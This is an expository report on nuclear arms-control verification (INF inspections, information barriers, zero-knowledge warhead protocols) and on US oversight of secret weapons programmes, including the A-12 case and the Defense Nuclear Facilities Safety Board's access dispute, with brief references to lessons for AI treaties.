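Both governments accepted some security risk from having the other's personnel so close. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes lasting friendships and marriages that began through the work at Votkinsk, where the Soviet defence ministry had hired young women as linguists. Either side's intelligence service could have tried to exploit such relationships. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that states accepted having inspectors near sensitive information, and argues that this is encouraging for inspections of AI hardware.

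### What inspectors could not detect

The gate inspectors at Votkinsk could not tell what happened inside the plant. They also did not open vehicles shorter than 14 m, so missile parts could in principle have left in smaller loads for assembly elsewhere. The INF Treaty relied on satellites and other inspections to help cover such gaps. For up to three years, each side could ask the other six times a year to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base for mobile long-range missiles. The host had to open them within six hours and leave the missiles visible until 12 hours after receiving the request.

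Neither treaty tracked all nuclear warheads. The INF Treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads, and the owner removed them before destroying a missile. New START did not count warheads in storage, so a country could keep spares and later load them onto missiles that had room. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, although some bombers could carry many more.

Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START or New START, and concluded that they had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Intelligence agencies as well as inspectors contributed to this good record. From at least 2013 the United States raised concerns about Russian violations of the INF Treaty, and it withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The dispute was mainly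 about the 9M729 cruise missile, which Russia said did not exceed the permitted range. INF inspections had ended in 2001. Even if inspectors had still been at the Votkinsk gate, they would probably have missed the missile, because a company in Yekaterinburg had developed it.

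## Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Unlike New START, a treaty to dismantle warheads would require inspectors to confirm that the warheads were real. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon. Scientists have worked on instruments for such a proof since the 1990s. They have been more successful at hiding a warhead's design from inspectors than at showing inspectors that a reading is genuine.

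### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, Russia and the United States had more plutonium than their weapons needed. In 1996 they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could check that surplus material never went back into warheads. Much of the plutonium was still in weapon components whose properties were secret. Converting it to unclassified forms first would have made it easier to inspect, but could have taken decades.

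The three parties drafted a model agreement under which a state could not take material back once it had submitted it, as Mayhew explains in *Verification Is Possible*. They also concluded that the methods the IAEA normally used on plutonium could give away secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Inspectors would therefore get only a yes or no to three questions, known as attribute tests. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, set them out:

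1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1? Plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and weapon-grade plutonium contains little of it.
3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold? The parties had not yet set a figure and expected it to vary from one store to another.

Inspectors can check for plutonium and estimate its mass by measuring gamma rays and neutrons. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a sensitive gamma-ray detector can identify plutonium and measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts. A neutron multiplicity counter records how many neutrons arrive close together to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, and dividing that mass by the isotope ratio gives the mass of plutonium-239.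 For example, 180 g of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.06 would mean about 3 kg of plutonium-239, so the object would pass if the threshold were 2 kg.

The figures of 180 g and 0.06 would be secret, so the instrument needed an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only an agreed result. The planned instrument, the AVNG, would show a green light for yes and a red light for no. Its designers put the electronics in shielded cabinets to stop signals from getting in or out. They specified computers with no disk drives, programs on chips that nobody could rewrite, and memory that would lose all secret data when the power went off. The operator could only press a few switches.

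The AVNG had an open mode for unclassified plutonium, where inspectors saw all the data, and a secure mode for secret objects, where they saw only the lights. If anyone broke into the system in secure mode, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the data. The measuring electronics received no signal showing which mode was on. Accurate readings in open mode were therefore some evidence that readings were accurate in secure mode, although a hidden program might still recognise a secret object by its radiation.

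American scientists demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. A second followed the next summer, outside the Initiative, and tested six attributes, including the original three. Both prototypes had intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode. The faults took a long time to trace because secure mode hid the information needed to diagnose them. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way link to assure the inspector that the host was not using the display to tamper with the system.

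Testing the instrument was also difficult because inspectors could use only unclassified plutonium, which might be very different from the objects in the store. A proposed electronic simulator would imitate the pulses from a radiation detector, so that inspectors could test the system without relying on samples supplied by the host.

### Why the system never entered use

In 2002 the American and Russian governments announced that the study had fulfilled its mandate. They said they would instruct their experts to discuss further cooperation with the IAEA, but those talks never took place. Mayhew mainly blames a loss of political will. The parties had also not settled how the IAEA would check the equipment, who would pay, or when material would count as irreversibly removed from weapons use. One unofficial estimate of the cost was $10 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of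 disposing of the plutonium.

At a seminar summarised in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), Thomas Shea and Laura Rockwood, who had worked on the Initiative at the IAEA, called its closure a lost opportunity. They thought the Initiative had shown that the technical difficulties could be overcome. *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) presented the framework as ready for any nuclear-armed state to take up once the final details were finished.

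That seems optimistic, because the IAEA would still have had to satisfy itself that it could trust the AVNG's readings, which was the hardest of the unfinished details. American and Russian laboratories kept developing the device together until 2010, without the IAEA, and demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. This was good evidence that a host could accept it.

### Who handles the device last

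The host must certify an inspection device, making sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector must authenticate it, making sure that its measurements can be trusted. Each side would like to examine the device alone and then keep the other side away from it until the inspection.

If the IAEA supplied the device, the host's security staff would examine it by methods they would not disclose. According to Mayhew, they might reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If they did return it, the inspectors would have to wonder whether someone had altered it, while the host would suspect a hidden transmitter if the inspectors had it last. Once the device had measured a warhead, the host could not let inspectors take it apart, because it might still hold secret data.

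Under the Trilateral Initiative, all three parties would design, build and test the equipment together. This would help both sides trust the design, but someone would still have to look after the finished device between inspections.

Most projects end up assuming that the host will supply the equipment, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) observe in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. That makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult, since the host could build in a hidden switch that turns every light green. They suggest that the reverse might work better, with the inspector supplying a device that the host uses once and then keeps:

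1. The inspector provides a device that can show only pass or fail.
2. The host takes custody of it in front of the inspector and may test it.
3. The host measures the objects while the inspector watches, and commits to the results without revealing them. It might, for instance, put them in a sealed envelope.
4. The host takes the device apart to check that it was honest.
5. Once satisfied, the host releases the results.

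A dishonest inspector could still build a device that tested for something other than what was agreed, such as whether the plutonium weighed more than some secret value. Over 25 objects, the lights could reveal up to 25 such results. The host would have to find the trick when it took the device apart, before it released anything.

Duplicate devices can also help. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspector supplies *n* copies of the instrument and the host takes all but two of them apart. The inspector cannot predict which two will survive. If the inspector has rigged two copies, the chance that the host keeps exactly those two is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies. A single rigged copy would have a 2/*n* chance of surviving, or 20%, which would matter if one leaking device were enough for the inspector's purpose.

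Random selection can also protect the inspector when the host supplies the equipment. The inspector picks some devices at random for the inspection and takes others home to examine. Whichever side supplies the equipment, random selection works only if the examiners can recognise tampering. A modern chip has millions of parts, far too small for X-ray imaging to show individually, so both sides could take apart a hundred copies and miss the same hidden circuit in all of them.

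### Comparing a warhead with a template

Attribute tests have another weakness that would matter a great deal under a dismantlement treaty. A lump of weapon-grade plutonium can pass all three tests without ever having been part of a warhead. Once the parties fix the thresholds, the host also knows exactly how much plutonium it can remove without failing. If a component contains 3 kg and the threshold is 2 kg, the host could remove nearly 1 kg and still pass. The Trilateral Initiative could tolerate this because it aimed to lock away whatever plutonium the two states chose to submit.

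The main alternative is template comparison, in which inspectors accept one warhead as genuine and an instrument checks whether other objects of the same type match it. A fake would have to resemble the template in much more detail than a few thresholds require. But the measurements would also reveal much more about the design, so until the 2010s all proposals for template comparison relied on information barriers.

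In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers introduced in the 1980s to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice has two bags holding the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and for each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals.

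If each bag held 40 marbles and each of the last two buckets held 913, Bob would get a total of 953 each time. He would learn that the bags held the same number of marbles, but not that the number was 40. Alice could try to cheat by preparing one pair of buckets whose difference offset the difference between the bags, but this would work only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last, a one-in-ten chance.

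### How the zero-knowledge protocol works

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes the best-known version of the idea for warheads. The host shines a beam of high-energy neutrons through an object onto an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the array would normally record a rough picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture. If the object matches the template, the picture and its negative add up to a uniform grey.

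The proposed detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the bubbles remain until someone counts them. The tubes contain no electronics, so nobody can hide a program or a transmitter in them. Bubbles from separate exposures accumulate, which makes it possible to load the tubes in advance.

For example, one detector might record 10,000 bubbles with nothing in the beam, and both sides agree on this number as the target. With the template in the way, the detector would add only 3,700 bubbles. The host knows this from its own measurements, so it preloads the detector with about 6,300 bubbles and covers it so that the inspector cannot see them. A genuine warhead then brings the total to about 10,000.

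Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count, or 100 for the target of 10,000. If a fake let more neutrons through and added 4,200 to the count, the total would be about 10,500, five standard deviations too high. Fewer than one in a million measurements of a genuine warhead would miss the target by that much.

The preload must also vary at random, or repeated measurements would reveal how many bubbles the warhead added. If every preload contained exactly 6,300 bubbles, all the variation in the total would come from the 3,700 that the warhead added, so the standard deviation would be 61 instead of 100. An inspector who saw 100 such totals could estimate the 3,700 from their spread to within about 14%. A preload with the natural randomness of a neutron count prevents this. Its variance is 6,300 and that of the warhead's contribution is 3,700,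 so the total has a variance of 10,000 (a standard deviation of 100) however the count is divided between them. The inspector sees the same distribution of totals for any warhead design and could have predicted it before the inspection.

Inspectors must also stop the host from pairing a fake with a detector preloaded to hide the difference. If a fake adds 4,200 bubbles, the host could preload 5,800, and the total would again be 10,000. To prevent this, the host prepares all the detectors first, and the inspector then decides which one goes with which object.

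| Preload | Object | Bubbles added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,300 | Template or genuine warhead | 3,700 | 10,000 |
| 5,800 | Fake | 4,200 | 10,000 |
| 6,300 | Fake | 4,200 | 10,500 |
| 5,800 | Template | 3,700 | 9,500 |

With one template and one fake, the inspector has an even chance of pairing the objects with the detectors as the host hoped. The host must prepare new detectors for each round, so its chance of escaping detection for *k* rounds is (1/2)^*k*. Five rounds reduce it to about 3%, which Glaser (2015) rounds to 95% confidence for the inspector. The host might instead preload 6,050 for both objects, midway between the two correct values. Each total would be wrong by 250, or 2.5 standard deviations. That might pass once, but averaging four such rounds would halve the standard deviation, leaving the average five standard deviations from the target.

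Inspectors need fewer rounds when they check many warheads together. Philippe and colleagues consider 25 objects and a template, with 26 sets of detectors. If one object is a fake and the host has prepared a special set for it, the inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of pairing the two, so the host has a 96% chance of being caught. A mismatch would also leave part of the picture visible and reveal some of the host's secrets, which gives the host a further reason not to cheat.

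### Objections from a weapons laboratory

An honest host could also reveal secrets by mistake. A team at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on American nuclear weapons, reviewed the protocol in Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. If the warhead was slightly misaligned with the detectors, the result would show the edges of its parts. If someone forgot to switch on the neutron source, the inspector would see the whole preload and could use it to reconstruct an image of the warhead.

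Small errors might also become detectable over many inspections. Suppose a slight misalignment always adds 10 bubbles to one detector. This would be too small to notice in a single measurement with a standard deviation of 100 bubbles. But averaging 900 measurements would reduce the uncertainty to about 3.3 bubbles, enough to reveal the extra 10.

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. An inspector could still see that some totals were wrong, but not which parts of the warhead differed. Marleau and colleagues also considered letting the host check the results before showing them to the inspector, but a host that could withhold bad results would undo much of the benefit of the inspector's random choice.

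They also pointed out that computers can repeat a test quickly, but each warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so they doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few tens of measurements per object. Two countries that dismantled warheads would probably also want to convince the rest of the world that they had done so. Cryptographers usually try to prevent proof from being passed on in this way. In a classic zero-knowledge proof, Bob cannot convince anyone else, because he could have invented the record of the exchange.

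The reviewers nevertheless thought the inspector's last-minute choice could be valuable with almost any kind of detector. It gives the inspector a real part in a measurement the host otherwise controls, so the inspector has to trust the equipment less.

### Testing the idea on metal cubes

Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated the system in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* before anyone built it. The test object was a ball of nested shells that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment, and the fake had lead in place of the tungsten. They set the test to wrongly reject 5% of genuine objects, with a repeat measurement to clear them. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes.

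Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then reported a physical experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a black hood and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. They repeated each measurement ten times and added up the counts, for a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

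When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the counts scattered around the target about as much as chance would predict. Three fakes failed by enormous margins: one with the pattern reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The last fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and its counts deviated by an amount that a genuine object would reach by chance only 1.3% of the time. Inspectors would have caught it with a 5% rejection threshold but not with a 1% threshold.

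The experiment showed that preloading works with real detectors. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work on warheads, because it used a single neutron energy, viewed the objects from one direction and included no nuclear material. The noise was also greater than in the ideal protocol, mainly because of uncertainty in calibrating the detectors. The host would have to deal with such errors, since some could leak information if inspectors measured many genuine warheads.

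### Telling uranium from lead

High-energy neutrons are good at showing shapes but poor at distinguishing isotopes. A host might therefore replace the weapon-grade plutonium in a warhead with a cheaper material that blocked neutrons equally well. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a different system to prevent this.

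The MIT system uses high-energy X-rays. Each isotope absorbs them strongly at a few precise energies and then emits gamma rays, an effect known as nuclear resonance fluorescence. The beam passes through the warhead and hits a foil containing the same isotopes. If the warhead contains a lot of uranium-238, that uranium removes much of the beam at the energies it absorbs, so the uranium in the foil gives off a weaker signal. The detectors measure only the foil's emissions. Since the host keeps the foil's composition secret, the inspector cannot tell whether a weak signal means a thick warhead or a thin foil. But the inspector can compare two objects by measuring both with the same foil.

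Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the method with depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosives. They made fakes by replacing the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They expressed each object's difference from its template in standard deviations and set the alarm threshold at three.

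| Object | Difference in uranium signal from template |
|---|---|
| The same uranium object, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced by lead, two measurements | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Twice as thick, all uranium replaced by lead | 10.7 |
| Twice as thick, half the uranium replaced by lead | 4.6 |

The method detected every fake and cleared the genuine object, although day-to-day changes in the beam used up more than half the margin. Each measurement took around an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes that matter most in them give weaker signals, so the same equipment would need several orders of magnitude longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could detect lead in place of uranium-235 in one warhead model in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle. They estimated about five hours for the hardest plutonium model.

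The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see a full spectrum rather than just a pass or fail result. The spectrum contains several peaks for each isotope, and an inspector might combine them into enough equations to work out both the warhead and the foil. The host could guard against this by putting extra plates of warhead material in the beam. The inspector could then estimate only the total thickness of the warhead and plates, which would set an upper limit on the warhead's thickness.

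### How much an inspector learns

These systems protect secrets to different degrees, so a host choosing between them would want to measure how much each one leaks. In *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, Macdonald and Kemp (2018) proposed measuring this by how much closer an inspector's beliefs move to the truth. Suppose the inspector gives the true design a probability of 10% before the inspection and 40% afterwards. The inspector has learned log₂(0.4/0.1), or 2 bits. If the data mislead the inspector, so that this probability falls, the learning is negative.

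The average learning over many measurements is the sum of two parts:

learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

Here Θ stands for the warhead's properties and X for the data. The term I(Θ; X), which Macdonald and Kemp call natural learning, measures how strongly the data depend on the design. The host can calculate it without knowing the inspector's beliefs. The other term, corrective learning, measures how far the true distribution of the data, p_true, differs from what the inspector expected, p₀. It is never negative, so natural learning is the least that an inspector will learn on average, and there is no general upper limit on that average.

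A pass-or-fail display shows the difference. If every genuine warhead gets a green light, the light doesn't depend on the design, and natural learning is zero. But an inspector who had expected only a one-in-eight chance of a green light would gain log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of corrective learning. The host would not mind, because the inspector has learned only that the claim was true. With an ideal zero-knowledge protocol and an honest host, both terms are zero, since the total follows the same known distribution for every design.

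A more common measure of what the inspector learns, the fall in the inspector's uncertainty, can be wrong. Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads whose readings the host had disguised with a secret random number. The inspector grew steadily more certain of a value that was wrong by 9.5 on average, when the true values averaged 40. This registered as learning on the common measure, whereas Macdonald and Kemp's own measure usually fell.

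To use the new measure, a host must guess what inspectors already believe and decide which properties matter most. Two governments could therefore agree on the formula but disagree about whether a system was safe, and be unable to explain why to each other because those judgments are sensitive.

### Removing the digital electronics

Bubble detectors avoid electronics, but they only count neutrons. Most methods that identify isotopes need electronics to sort their signals. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips are much easier to examine. Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier with no software or digital chips, using about 500 separate parts such as resistors, capacitors and transistors. Each part is about a centimetre across, so either side could X-ray it or take it apart.

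The instrument sends short pulses of neutrons through an object to a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time can be used to work out its energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies, which leaves gaps in the arrivals at the corresponding times. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive during periods agreed in advance and blocks the rest, and a row of small lights shows the total in binary. Signals that might contain other secrets pass through only 15 of the circuit's parts.

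Kowitt and colleagues compared highly enriched uranium with a depleted uranium fake. They counted neutrons that arrived 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, which uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and neutrons that arrived 95 to 105 microseconds after it, which neither type of uranium absorbs strongly. Dividing the first rate by the second gave 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six standard deviations. A sheet of partly enriched uranium in the beam took the place of the secret foil that would disguise the real values.

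This is probably the most promising answer so far to the problem of who handles the device last, because both sides can check the parts instead of trusting whoever had custody. But besides the simple circuit, the system includes a detector, power supply, cables and neutron source, and Kowitt and colleagues did not work out how to authenticate these. They also acknowledged that someone could still slip in a doctored component during manufacture or shipping. The neutron source was unsteady, so the main result uses only the two days when it worked well. The team has not yet tested the circuit with plutonium, or with fakes that have the right material in the wrong shape.

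### Trusting the first template

Every template method depends on the first warhead being genuine. Marleau and colleagues noted that all the objects a host presented could match one another and still be empty containers. An attribute test could show that the first object contained plutonium, but not that it was a working weapon.

The usual proposal is for inspectors to choose a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a country that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defences. Choosing several and comparing them would give more assurance. Suppose 20% of the deployed warheads of one type were identical fakes and inspectors picked three. There would be a 48% chance of picking both real and fake warheads, in which case the comparison would expose the fraud. If all three matched, the chance that they were all fakes would be only about 1.5%.

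Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody swapped the template on its way from the missile base to the dismantlement plant. If the host swapped it even once, every fake made to match the substitute would pass. Preventing a swap is harder with the zero-knowledge protocol than with other template methods, because the protocol needs the template itself at each inspection, not just a stored measurement of it. Seals, cameras and escorts would have to protect the template for as long as the treaty lasted, inside facilities the host controlled. Vavrek and colleagues left the problem open because a full solution requires classified knowledge of how a country stores and moves its warheads.

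## Congressional and safety oversight of secret weapons programmes

The United States relies on cleared domestic overseers for its most secret weapons programmes and its warhead plants. They are allowed to see the classified information that an information barrier would hide from an inspector. But they can't ask about a programme they have never heard of, and they get most of their information from the people they oversee.

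### Who in Congress learns of a secret programme

A special access programme has tighter controls than its classification level would normally require. Even people with a Top Secret clearance need individual approval from the programme's managers. In December 1987 Congress began requiring the Pentagon to report on these programmes to the committees that oversee defence and its budget. Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out four main duties.

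| Deadline | What the committees receive |
|---|---|
| 1 March each year | The total budget request for special access programmes and, for each one, a brief description, milestones, past costs and estimated future costs |
| 1 February each year | Notice of each new programme, the reason for its special status, its estimated cost, and any existing programmes with similar technology or a similar mission |
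| 14 days before a change | Notice that the Pentagon plans to reclassify a programme or make secret information about it public |
| 30 days before a start | Notice that the Pentagon intends to begin a programme |

Congress added the 30-day wait in 1990. It lets the committees object before work begins, when stopping a programme still costs little.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon must still submit the two annual reports. According to notes in the U.S. Code, a general reduction in reporting duties ended the requirement at the end of 2021. But another section of the Code, on secret programmes elsewhere in the government, still describes the Pentagon as having to submit reports under the 1987 law. The reduction did not affect the 30-day notice.

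Programmes also differ in how much the government admits. The Pentagon confirms that an acknowledged programme exists but keeps its details secret. Even the existence of an unacknowledged programme is secret, and the public budget may not show where its money goes. The reporting duties cover both kinds. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has left out of the normal reports after deciding that including it would harm national security.

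The Secretary must still give the information about a waived programme, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The law counts the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, plus the defence subcommittee of each Appropriations committee, so at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress must be told. The others vote on the defence budget without knowing that it includes the programme.

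Those few members also have little help. Members of Congress can see secrets because of their office, but their staff need clearances and separate approval for each special access programme. In 1997 a commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that officials briefed senior members on waived programmes only orally, and other members and staff only occasionally. A senator briefed this way on a new aircraft has no papers to study, and may have nobody to ask whether the cost estimate is plausible except the officials who produced it.

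The rules for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds warheads, are similar but slightly looser, because the U.S. Code lets its head waive the 30-day wait as well as the reports. Congress has also tried to keep its own access from shrinking. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Defense may not cut the defence committees off from classified programmes they could see when the defence act for fiscal 2022 became law.

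### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and has a legal right to their records. If an agency refuses, the head of GAO can send a written demand and eventually sue. The President or the White House budget director can block a lawsuit by certifying that the records are protected, for example as internal deliberations, and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. GAO also cannot sue over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

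In 2002, in its first lawsuit for access to records, GAO asked a court to make Vice President Dick Cheney release records about an energy policy group. The judge ruled that the head of GAO had no standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. Although the case did not concern weapons, it gave every agency less reason to fear a lawsuit from GAO. Auditors also need a special access programme's approval before they can see anything in it, so delay may block an audit as effectively as a refusal.

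Inspectors general investigate the department that employs them and report to its head and to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can normally see any of the department's records. But the Secretary of Defense may stop an audit or investigation that requires access to operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must report the decision to Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to explain it.

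The duty to explain probably discourages formal refusals, because it creates a record that hostile members of Congress can use. It gives inspectors general less protection against a president who wants to replace them. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law.

### The A-12

In January 1988, a few weeks after Congress passed the reporting law, the US Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. The contract covered eight aircraft and limited the Navy's payment to about $4.8 billion, and the companies had to cover anything above that. The Navy ran the A-12 as a special access programme, so few people outside the programme could see the cost reports or learn that the aircraft was getting too heavy.

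In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney finished a review of the Pentagon's main aircraft programmes and recommended that Congress continue with the A-12, though in smaller numbers. About five weeks later, the companies building the plane told the Navy that its first flight would be late and that costs would exceed the limit by more than they could absorb.

A Navy lawyer, Chester Paul Beach, investigated and issued his report that November. The Navy's cost analysts had projected a large overrun, but the programme manager gave his superiors the most optimistic estimates. An analyst on the Secretary's staff had also projected an overrun, but the warning did not reach Cheney before he spoke to Congress. Beach blamed a culture in which managers felt pressure to report good news, and doubted that it was unique to the Navy. The Navy removed or censured three officers, and the Pentagon's head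 of acquisition resigned.

Secrecy can't fully explain why the overruns were hidden, because managers of unclassified programmes hide them too. Its main effect was probably to reduce the number of people who could contradict the official estimate. Suppose each outsider who sees the cost reports has a 10% chance of spotting the problem and getting someone to listen. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 27% with three outsiders and 88% with twenty. The difference would be smaller if the outsiders all relied on briefings from the same manager.

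Cheney cancelled the A-12 on 7 January 1991. The government had paid about $2.7 billion and had no aircraft. It demanded $1.35 billion back, and the companies sued. They argued that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth technology, gained from earlier secret aircraft, that they had needed to build the A-12. If they were right, the secrecy controls had kept information from the aircraft's builders as well as its overseers.

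No court could settle that argument. Military secrets leaked while lawyers were gathering evidence, and the Air Force warned that gathering more would risk further disclosures. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents a court from deciding such a defence, each side should keep the money it already has. The case ended in 2014, when the companies agreed to provide the Navy with aircraft and credits worth $400 million, about 15% of what the government had paid.

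### A safety board with inspectors on site

The danger at plants that make and dismantle warheads is often to the workers and the people who live nearby. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made legislators doubt that the Department of Energy could oversee itself while under pressure to produce weapons. According to GAO's September 2025 review, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the board has about 110 staff for about 100 facilities at ten sites. About 65% of the staff have technical jobs, which is fewer than one technical employee per facility.

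The board keeps resident inspectors at five sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Pantex, Savannah River and Oak Ridge. Engineers not based on site cover the other five. A resident inspector can go into the plant, read its safety analyses and talk to its workers, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk had to stay outside the factory. An inspector who is there every week has a good chance of noticing when standards slip gradually. Some proposals for evaluators based inside AI companies follow the same idea.

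The law requires the Secretary of Energy to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board considers necessary. This reverses the usual need-to-know rule, because the overseer decides what it needs to see. DNFSB (2026) interprets the law as letting the Secretary refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for their duties.

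The board does not oversee the safety of weapon designs, but it can obtain information about weapons when it needs it for its work. For example, workers at the Pantex plant in Texas use electrical testers when assembling and dismantling warheads. The board needs some information about a warhead to judge whether a faulty tester could send stray current into it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes formal recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer in writing but may reject. The board cannot order the Department of Energy to carry them out or impose fines. In January 2024 it found that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible transport accidents, such as a vehicle carrying radioactive material going off a cliff, and recommended that the department correct this. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the tritium facilities at Savannah River,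 the board required it to report every year on safety improvements there.

Publicity gives the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations some of their force. Its resident inspectors write weekly reports, which the board has normally posted on its website. They wrote 249 in fiscal 2025, or nearly one a week for each site, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. Many safety problems can be described without revealing secrets such as what a plant's plutonium parts look like. For example, the board publicly criticised the designers of a plutonium plant at Savannah River for assuming that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation.

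### The dispute over Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the board. The order sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the sites, as Defense Daily reported at the time. It also allowed officials to withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and its definition of public health and safety left out workers on the sites.

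At a public hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they had struggled to get information since the change. Some of that information was about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

The board was in a weak position to contest the department's refusals. Its chairman had privately proposed abolishing it the year before, and two outside reviews in 2018 blamed its poor performance mainly on divisive relations among its members, as GAO recounts. Congress nevertheless sided with the board on access. The defence act for fiscal 2020 narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusal. It also forbade the board to publish protected deliberative information, which implies that the board had a right to see such material.

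The department then revised the order, but the two agencies still interpreted the new version differently. In 2022, at the direction of Congress, they signed a memorandum of understanding and a supplementary agreement covering documents, meetings and databases. Reaching this settlement took almost four years, even though the law was fairly clear and Congress had backed the board.

### A board with one member

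The settlement began to break down while the board was losing its members. The board should have five members, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and needs three for a quorum. It has not had all five since 2017. In January 2025 the chair left and the board lost its quorum for the second time in its history. Thomas Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). By the summer of 2026 the President had announced no nominees.

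The same 2020 defence act that protected the board's access had made this worse by barring members from staying on after their terms, except to preserve a quorum. The aim was to ensure turnover after the quarrels of 2018. Because the board no longer had a quorum, the exception did not apply to Summers, and he had to leave when his term ended.

Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, at which it could subpoena witnesses. GAO explained that after a year without one, the agency could offer essentially only non-binding advice. The agency reached that point in January 2026. Before leaving, Summers delegated limited powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*). The staff have kept working. In October 2025, for example, the agency sent the department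 a report on the Los Alamos plutonium facility (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

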